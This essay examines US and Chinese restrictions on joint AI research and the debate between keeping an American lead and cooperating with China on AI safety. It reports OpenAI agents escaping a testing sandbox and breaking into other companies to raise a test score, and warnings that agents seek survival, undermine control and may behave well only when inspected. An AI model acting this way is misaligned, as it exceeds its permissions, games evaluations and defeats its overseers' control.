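The same compromise bill renewed a narrower restriction on Defense Department research funding. According to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), the department may not fund a university to do fundamental research with a foreign academic institution on its "Section 1286 list", or with that institution's employees. The list names institutions that the department considers a security concern. An official can waive the ban if a waiver serves national security.

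Universities had supported this version. More than a dozen higher education associations opposed the SAFE Research Act but backed renewal of the list-based ban in a letter that the Association of American Medical Colleges published in November (AAMC, 2025). They liked that the ban relied on a list their members already checked.

A list is easier to follow than a vague definition, but officials can add to it without a vote in Congress. In July 2026 the department added prominent civilian universities to the list, which now has 130 institutions, most of them Chinese. The additions extended the ban to more of the partners that US universities had hoped to keep when they endorsed it.

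On 17 August the department told 30 American universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report within two weeks. The American Council on Education complained that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The department published the results on 19 October, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Its release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, reports more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list. The release shows that universities cut ties the law had not required them to cut, but it does not break the total down by subject, so it cannot be used to measure how much AI safety research stopped.

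The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university computer science, announced a similar ban on 8 July 2026. It covers organisations on 12 US government lists, according to Ohio State University. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* explains that grants may not pay for research with these organisations or their employees. Senior people on an NSF project also may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research money from it.

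NSF's ban on collaborations reaches nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a *Science* article summarised in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. NSF had previously tried to weigh the risks of each collaboration against its benefits. It planned for the ban to take effect during fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but had already begun applying the limits in some reviews of proposals and awards, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*.

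Moolenaar had since proposed a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA. It would forbid anyone to use federal research money to collaborate with a listed organisation or an "individual associated with" one. It has no five-year lookback and would not restrict privately funded work. But it counts co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students as collaboration when they are part of a federally funded project, and the president and three cabinet secretaries could add further lists.

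SIRA's waiver is more generous than the one in the SAFE Research Act. An agency could approve a collaboration that is essential to a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose that scientists could not reasonably achieve alone. A joint test of safeguards in Chinese might qualify if an agency head were willing to defend it to Congress.

In June 2026 Moolenaar offered SIRA's text as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, according to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*. The House later passed the bill by 216 votes to 212. Moolenaar's office says the bill included all three amendments he submitted. Two concern Chinese robots and Chinese-made monitoring technology on railcars. The third may be SIRA, but this is unconfirmed.

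The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would instead extend the existing limit on work with certain academic institutions and make the Defense Department's research security programme permanent in law. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding would have to appoint a chief research security officer, according to AAU. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the committee's, so a broad ban could still survive negotiations or be dropped, as it was in 2025.

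### Foreign grants and visas

Some restrictions affect partners in other countries as well as China. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, stopped issuing grants that let an American university pass part of the money to a foreign partner, whether British, Canadian or Chinese. It said it would first create a system for tracking such payments. The measure matters less for most AI safety research than for medicine, except in research that involves both, such as tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens.

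A proclamation Trump signed in 2020, and Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of applying civilian technology to military ends. It exempts undergraduates. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, went much further and promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Trump softened this within weeks and in August spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. Rubio's announcement may still deter doctoral students deciding where to spend five years.

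Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The payment applies to every nationality. A company can afford $100,000 for a top engineer much more easily than a university or a small safety organisation can. A federal district judge declared the payment unlawful, and the government appealed. In June 2026 the judge temporarily suspended his order so that officials could ask a higher court to keep the payment in place.

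### Access to American models

Researchers also need access to the models, and American companies decide who can use their closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or another country it does not serve. These restrictions are commercial terms that the companies can change at any time. The Biden administration had issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

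In June 2026 a broader restriction, which has since ended, cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. Unlike a restriction by country, one by nationality can exclude a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford while leaving an American in Shanghai unaffected. Without exemptions it would also exclude British government evaluators, whose tests of American models have led the companies to fix weaknesses. Even a short interruption may force evaluators to restart an unfinished test on a newer version of the model.

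One argument for limiting access is that Chinese companies use it to copy American models through distillation. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This gives the developer the benefit of expensive training for much less money, without access to the original model's weights. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but American companies object when a rival distils their models in breach of the terms of use.

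OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just impressed the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Two months later Kratsios accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

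DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the companies hold the account records and a model that answers like ChatGPT may have learned to do so from the public web. Anthropic's figures are specific enough to take seriously, but they cover only how much the accounts collected and don't measure how much that improved the Chinese models.

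The accusation creates a problem for safety researchers because a thorough evaluation can look like distillation. Both involve sending a model thousands of systematic questions, often automatically, to draw out its full abilities. A company that blocks suspicious traffic from China may also block honest testers. Registering known evaluators would help, but the company would have to trust the Chinese institution that vouched for them.

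### China's own limits on researchers

China restricts contact as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage over Beijing. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely abroad and that the company was holding their passports.

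China's limits on joint research are harder to study than the American ones. American scientists can read a bill, see how its definitions affect them and oppose it, as 750 have done, while a Chinese scientist may learn of a restriction through a phone call. The exit protections in the renewed US–China science agreement cover only visiting scientists, so they don't help Chinese researchers whose government or employer stops them from travelling abroad. China's data security laws can also require official approval before a laboratory sends certain data abroad. American restrictions therefore explain only part of any decline in joint work, and lifting them all would not by itself restore it.

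### A joint test with a Beijing laboratory

Suppose a team at a US university wants to test whether a Chinese open model's safeguards withstand attacks in both English and Chinese. It would like to work with a Beijing laboratory whose researchers know the model and the language better.

Testing the model alone is straightforward. The team can download the weights, run the attacks on its own computers and publish what it finds, because none of the funding rules treats the use of a public model as collaboration with its maker. (The Pentagon's list does warn grant-holders against using equipment from listed institutions, but downloaded weights are not obviously equipment.)

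The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety, would be an obvious partner for a US research team. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the academy to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The team could still send it published papers and public code, but might need a licence to ship hardware or private software.

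The source of the money then decides most of the rest. The table assumes that the laboratory is on the list each rule uses.

| Rule | Status | Joint test on a grant the rule covers | Joint test with private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department ban | In force | Barred without a waiver | Not barred, but the department calls such ties a compliance risk |
| NSF ban | Planned for fiscal 2027, already used in some reviews | Barred | Allowed if no senior member of an NSF project has a post at the laboratory or takes its money |
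| SIRA | Proposed | Barred without a waiver | Allowed |
| SAFE Research Act | Dropped in December 2025 | Barred without a waiver | Could have cost the team its other federal grants |

The team can probably go ahead if it uses private money. It should keep separate accounts and avoid using students or computers that an NSF or Pentagon grant pays for. It should also agree in advance to publish, since a promise to keep results secret could end the export exemption. If the tests reveal a serious way around the model's safeguards, the two groups will have to either publish something dangerous or ask a lawyer whether they can keep discussing it.

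They may also want to compare the Chinese model with an American one such as Claude. Anthropic's terms don't allow the Beijing researchers to use Claude from China, so the Americans would have to run that half of the comparison. Meetings would be easiest online because the Chinese scientists might struggle to get a US visa or their employer's permission to travel.

A safer design is for the two groups to work in parallel. Each tests the same public model with its own money, publishes its method and results, and reads the other's paper. This avoids joint authorship and the exchange of private data, but the Americans lose much of what they wanted from a partner, including help working out why an attack succeeded in Chinese and failed in English.

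## The case for keeping the lead and refusing international limits

To many of the politicians behind these limits, losing some joint research with China is a small price for staying ahead of it. They reason about international rules on AI in a similar way. The best-known advocates are Trump, Vance and Kratsios, along with David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI policy, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Moolenaar chairs. They disagree on some points, but their speeches and documents support an argument with four premises:

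1. Whichever country leads in AI will hold decisive economic and military power.
2. An authoritarian state in that position would be more dangerous than the technology itself.
3. International bodies would restrain the United States but not China, or would spread Chinese norms.
4. A country best secures AI safety at home, by testing models, getting companies to control their own systems and keeping a margin over its rivals.

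The case depends mostly on distrust of international bodies, because someone who accepted everything else on the list could still want a treaty if she thought it would bind China.

### A race with a winner

At the start of the White House's *Winning the Race AMERICA’S AI ACTION PLAN* (2025), Trump wrote that breakthroughs in fields such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", and that the United States therefore had to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He was blunter in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat for CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November 2026. According to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he said that whoever wins the race wins, and that only the United States and China are in it.

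The case for keeping the lead is partly economic. A country whose AI systems can do research and engineering should develop other technologies faster, including better AI, so an early lead might grow by itself. The leading country also gains customers. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. The case is also military, because armed forces with better AI could find weaknesses in an enemy's software, or plan operations faster than the enemy can respond.

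But the AI race may have no end point at which one country has won. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, called AI the biggest transformation since the Industrial Revolution. Britain led that revolution, and Germany and the United States still caught up. A defender of Trump's view could reply that Britain's lead lasted for decades and was decisive for the countries it colonised. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could also grow too quickly for anyone to close. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and a government that waits to find out may act too late.

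### Selling chips to China

Supporters of this position disagree about how to keep the lead. Sacks argued in 2025 that refusing to sell China less advanced American chips would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to compete with American companies elsewhere. The Select Committee would rather deny China the chips. Moolenaar objected when the administration reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025. He objected again that December, when Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, which Moolenaar said could help China catch up. According to VOA, the United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, including sales of the H200.

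Sacks and Moolenaar both think that leadership brings power, but they measure leadership differently. Sacks looks mainly at the American share of the world market, while Moolenaar's committee looks at the gap in computing power. The committee's policy fits better with the hope of using a lead to make AI safe, because every advanced chip a Chinese laboratory buys reduces the time American companies could spend on testing. Sacks reasonably answers that a Chinese industry without American chips will learn to make its own, and export controls will then no longer reach it. The better policy depends on how fast Huawei can improve and expand production, which cannot be determined from the four premises.

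### A worse danger than the technology

In Paris, Vance argued against letting authoritarian governments lead in AI. He said that some had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, capture foreign data and create propaganda, according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The Select Committee made similar accusations about DeepSeek's chatbot in April 2025, reporting that it sent Americans' data to China and shaped its answers to suit the Communist Party. The argument is that no one should want a government that already uses today's AI in these ways to control something much more powerful.

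This premise also requires AI to be fairly safe, or at least controllable, and Trump has repeatedly said it is. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that in September 2026 he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told him that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Two months later, Douthat reminded Trump that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Lautier reports that Trump said the risk was not as real as people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it. Trump added that he had advised the head of a large AI company, whom he did not name, to prepare to go to prison.

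Kratsios worries more about what governments might do in the name of safety. In New Delhi he argued that preoccupation with risk becomes an excuse for centralised bureaucracy, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

People who fear loss of control object that it no longer matters which country built a system once its maker cannot stop it. When Douthat asked whether competition with China justified accepting the dangers, Trump answered that Beijing would go on developing the technology anyway, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, even for someone who takes the 10% figure seriously. It is much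 weaker against an agreement under which both countries stop, because China would then go on only if it cheated.

### Why leaving a forum costs little

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said the way to a good future lay in "the independence and sovereignty of nations". NBC News Clone's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* contrasts his position with the calls for more cooperation from many leaders that week.

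In New Delhi he told other governments that they could look after their own people without joining global schemes that were "purely symbolic" or that required them to give up their national self-determination. By his reasoning, a country loses nothing of substance by leaving a forum that cannot bind its members, and leaving one that can frees it from rules that its own voters did not choose.

Kratsios's choice leaves out useful forums that don't bind their members. The administration has stayed in one of these, the network of safety institutes, so in practice it seems to accept that such forums exist.

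The fear that rules would restrain only the United States comes from a difference between the two political systems. If an American company broke an international rule, its employees might tell a journalist or a Senate committee, and someone might sue. The Communist Party controls China's courts and press, so a Chinese breach could stay secret for years. Trump touched on this difference when he told Douthat that whatever Xi says is law in China, while his own word does not have quite the same force. But a leader with that much authority can also make his country's companies keep an agreement if he wants to.

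China's own statements give Washington some reason to distrust it at the UN. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, told the Security Council at the same meeting that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. He also told the Council to reject "erecting high fences around a small yard", the Biden administration's image for its chip controls. American officials can fairly conclude that China wants UN rules partly to get around export controls. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* likewise argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and win influence abroad.

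Unlike Kratsios, CSIS concludes that China's opportunity grows as the United States withdraws from international bodies, because the remaining members still write texts and choose priorities. The AI Action Plan tells officials to counter Chinese influence in these bodies, but Kratsios wants the bodies to matter less. Axios (2025) pointed out that withdrawal might also leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to respond to an AI disaster.

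The administration argues that the country supplying a technology also shapes the norms for its use. If a hospital in Nairobi runs American models on American chips, American engineers have already made many of the decisions that a UN text would only recommend. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the White House wants to shape global norms by keeping its technological superiority, while still talking to allies about coordinated responses to some security threats. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described this approach at an Atlantic Council event in June 2026.

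Kratsios announced several programmes in New Delhi to make that more common. They include finance for developing countries that import American AI, help for local companies that want to build on it, and a Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers. He also announced an initiative for industry-led standards for AI agents. These measures could well influence how people use AI more than a declaration would. But they would do little to replace a forum where governments warn each other about accidents, and they do not reach the laboratories in China.

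Supporters of the UN panel, which only reviews research, say Washington has misunderstood it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told NBC News that regulation remains the responsibility of sovereign governments and that the UN only gives them a place to cooperate.

The American suspicion has some basis, though. In the same Security Council meeting where he praised the new panel, Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a legally binding ban on weapons that kill without human control. He was talking mainly about military uses, but the United States opposes those plans too. It told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". Scientific advice can also lead to binding rules. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty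 two years later.

Even so, a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and an American president cannot ratify one without two thirds of the Senate. The United States could have let the panel work and refused any later treaty, so its vote against the panel's members added very little protection.

Trump does not oppose all international rules. In his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, he promised that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. He was willing to use AI to help enforce an existing treaty, as long as the treaty did not restrict AI.

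### The White House accord

Kratsios says AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. At home, the administration relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to report safety tests to the government. Trump's own order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of models before release, and PPC Land (2026) describes the order as a return to where American policy had started. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). By then, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a group of trusted partners, and had just added 150 organisations to that group.

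The fullest example of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's demand that models not hack into systems in unintended ways to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

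Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to set dates. The table combines the accord with the deadlines in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
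| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord gives the administration's case some support. It names specific jobs inside each company, and within ten weeks the signatories had agreed when to fill them. No summit declaration since Bletchley has done that. The accord also deals with a danger that had already appeared in testing.

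The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, and two auditors may mean different things when they say a control works. The companies plan to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and say audits need standards. The safety institutes' network has already spent two years on similar measurement problems.

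Domestic controls also don't cover foreign models, so the argument depends on a lead over rivals. A country that is well ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model and still be first. Trump told CBS that China was about a year behind. If the gap is really a few months, fixing a single serious flaw could use up the whole lead, since nobody can predict how long a repair will take. American companies also compete with each other, so a lead over China doesn't give any one of them extra time. The best reply is that a short lead is still better than none, and that a country in second place would feel even more pressure to rush safety work. That is plausible, but no official has said how much of the lead the United States would be willing to give up, or who would decide.

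Trump came closest to addressing limits on AI in his *60 Minutes* interview. He recorded it three days after midterm elections in which Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). "I don't mind guardrails," he said, and he was ready to work on them with Democrats as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had none. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* notes that it is unclear how far his openness goes. An order he signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks Sacks to help prepare a federal replacement.

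China has binding rules on AI, though many serve censorship. Trump's condition concerns America's position relative to China's, so it counts against American limits that China does not match. A limit that slowed both countries equally would meet the condition, even though he has said he opposes international regulation of any kind.

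## The case that safety requires cooperation with China

A limit that slowed both countries would need China's agreement, and some prominent scientists have argued since 2023 that governments should seek one. The best known are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that today's AI builds on. They have signed joint statements with Chinese colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a related request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

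Advocates of cooperation argue that some AI failures would harm every country wherever they started, and that no country can prevent them alone while others build comparable systems. They also argue that because precautions take time and money, each side will adopt them only if it believes the other is doing the same. That belief depends on shared science and regular contact, which take years to build and are quickly lost.

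### Why one country's precautions are not enough

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton warned that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). The two are connected, because an agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task. Hinton also argued that governments will not work together against cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, since they use these against each other. But no government wants AI to take power away from people, so he thinks rivals could cooperate on preventing that.

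A large lead over China only delays the need for its help, though supporters of keeping the lead could argue that it removes that need. If China is a year behind, as Trump says, its laboratories will be able to build today's most dangerous American model in about a year, and by then the United States will want them to know how to control it.

Precautions depend on what the other side does mainly when they require a large sacrifice. A company will fix a flaw that embarrasses it whatever its rivals do, but it is less likely to delay its best model for six months unless they do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American companies as facing this problem, since all might prefer to slow down but none wants to do so alone. Bengio applied the same reasoning to countries when he told Transformer that an international agreement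 was in their "rational interest". "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?" he said.

The claim that this trust has to come from scientific contact is harder to support, because governments could also watch each other through spies, satellites or inspectors. But inspectors need to know what to look for, and scientists from both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

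### What the joint statements asked for

Bengio founded IDAIS with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the meetings. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

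| Meeting | Date | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing | March 2024 | A ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers and research on verification |
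| Shanghai | July 2025 | Mandatory safety checks, red lines that others can verify and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London | April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In Shanghai the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had placed such dangers mostly in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.)

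The Shanghai signatories asked governments to require developers to test advanced models rigorously, let experts attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They asked countries to agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked researchers to look for ways to build safety into AI systems from the start.

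In Beijing, the scientists wanted to forbid building systems that could do certain things, which might have ruled out many useful models as their abilities grew. The Shanghai red lines apply to what a model does, so companies can build a more capable one as long as it does not, for example, copy itself to an outside computer. Rivals should find this easier to accept, but compliance is harder to check because a model that can recognise a test may respect the red lines only during inspections.

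The London statement is narrower and more practical. Its signatories warned that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, or by April 2027. They said the leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility for coordination. Their focus on criminals and terrorists also avoided the difficulty Hinton had raised, since two governments that hack each other may both want to keep the same tools away from such groups.

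Much of the London programme does not require cooperation with China, though. According to the full London statement, the scientists wanted each leading country to develop its own ability to test models for cyber and biological dangers. They also wanted governments and developers to set thresholds at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Washington could do both by itself. Two other requests do need other countries. The scientists wanted governments to share signs that someone is using AI for an attack, and to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening in one country is not enough, because a buyer refused there can try a supplier in another.

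The signatories also expect a serious AI disaster to damage the AI industry worldwide, just as the Chernobyl disaster damaged the nuclear industry, including companies with much safer reactors. If they are right, an American company has a commercial interest in the safety of its Chinese competitors' systems.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the open letter of 28 July 2026, people who build the models asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). In automated development, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to this and that its effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict,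 according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready if slowing down ever becomes necessary, and the employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request is modest, but it addresses a gap. If the US and Chinese governments decided tomorrow to slow down together, neither would have a tested way to check that the other had done so.

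A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

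The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. The signatories would probably earn less if AI development slowed, so their support deserves some weight. The two companies might also want a government to restrain their competitors, but that motive explains the individual signatures less well.

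Some of the letter's supporters distrust China. Shortly before Anthropic endorsed it, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on distillation. The two positions are consistent, because someone who fears a Chinese lead has a strong reason to want any slowdown to include China. The letter is evidence that insiders want international tools for pacing AI, but it does not show that every signatory supports joint research with Chinese laboratories.

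### What the US retreat costs on this view

The most visible loss from the US retreat is a common account of the evidence. For the second *International AI Safety Report*, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. Yao and Zhang of Tsinghua were among the senior advisers. Washington declined to back the report. An American negotiator can still cite its findings to a Chinese counterpart, but the counterpart can ask why the US government has not accepted them.

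Early warning could be worth more. Because OpenAI published what its agents had done, Chinese engineers could learn about the escape without any dialogue. A Chinese company might not be free to disclose a similar accident, and American laboratories might then hear of it only if someone in China knew whom to call and was allowed to call them. In 2025 Concordia AI and institutions including the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants in such meetings can work out which accidents deserve a call, but they cannot order a company to report one.

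The retreat also makes compatible tests less likely. In a Shanghai speech published by the United Nations, the speaker argued that "Systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders." The United States has lost less here than critics sometimes imply, because China was never in the network of safety institutes and the two governments had run no joint tests before 2025. Scientists also continue to agree on research priorities without Washington's help. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had contributors from Tsinghua, Huawei, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Microsoft. It includes secure facilities for testing models and ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

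The last harm from the US retreat is that fewer Americans and Chinese may know each other when a crisis comes. The retreat has not ended these relationships. IDAIS has held two of its five meetings since Trump returned to office, and the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026. Other groups have made similar trips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written by Americans who went there to discuss loss of control, argues that engaging China on shared risks serves American interests.

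But the circle of participants is small. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, joined Hinton and Yao for a meeting with Shanghai's leader in 2025. He also took part in a Tsinghua University discussion with a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, moderated by Xue Lan, who has signed several IDAIS statements. Hinton and Yao are in their late seventies. Their successors will come from today's doctoral students, who are less likely to work together because of American funding and visa rules and Chinese travel restrictions. That damage would take a decade to show and may be the hardest part of the retreat to reverse.

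### The comparison with Cold War scientists

IDAIS follows the example of the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for such a meeting in a 1955 manifesto, and the first took place two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The AI scientists made the comparison at their meeting in Beijing, where they said that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

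Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with helping to bring about arms-control treaties. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so the magazine is not a neutral source. The history of the nuclear test ban supports a more modest claim. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic instruments, called black boxes, on each other's territory to detect underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to accept a few, but the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

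The scientists had produced a usable idea and got it to the top of the Soviet government, but they could not make either government accept inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis probably did more than any conference to make the leaders want a treaty. The world's nuclear arsenals then kept growing until the mid-1980s. Bengio told Transformer that countries had managed nuclear risks by getting each other to follow rules. That is true, but the rules came slowly and left both sides able to destroy each other.

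AI is a harder case. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but a company can train or copy a model without anyone outside noticing. Governments owned the bombs and could negotiate over them directly, whereas most frontier models belong to private companies whose customers want better ones. Many early Pugwash physicists had worked on nuclear weapons, but most IDAIS signatories are academics, who may not know what a company's newest model can do. The test ban treaty came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, and AI systems would change drastically in that time.

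Foreign contact has been easier for AI scientists than it was for Soviet physicists, who needed permission for almost all of it. American and Chinese AI researchers have studied at the same universities and read each other's papers for decades. Yao taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua.

### Signatures without authority

Critics of these dialogues point out that the statements bind nobody, and none of the five has become an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Supporters reply that unofficial talks exist to prepare proposals that officials cannot yet make. The Venice signatories suggested that countries could eventually enforce global safety standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance. But a government would have to adopt that idea, and the scientists cannot force one to.

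A more damaging objection is that Chinese scientists cannot speak against their government. Some of the Chinese signatories are close to the government. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and two others who signed in Shanghai work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Western participants therefore cannot assume they are hearing independent opinions.

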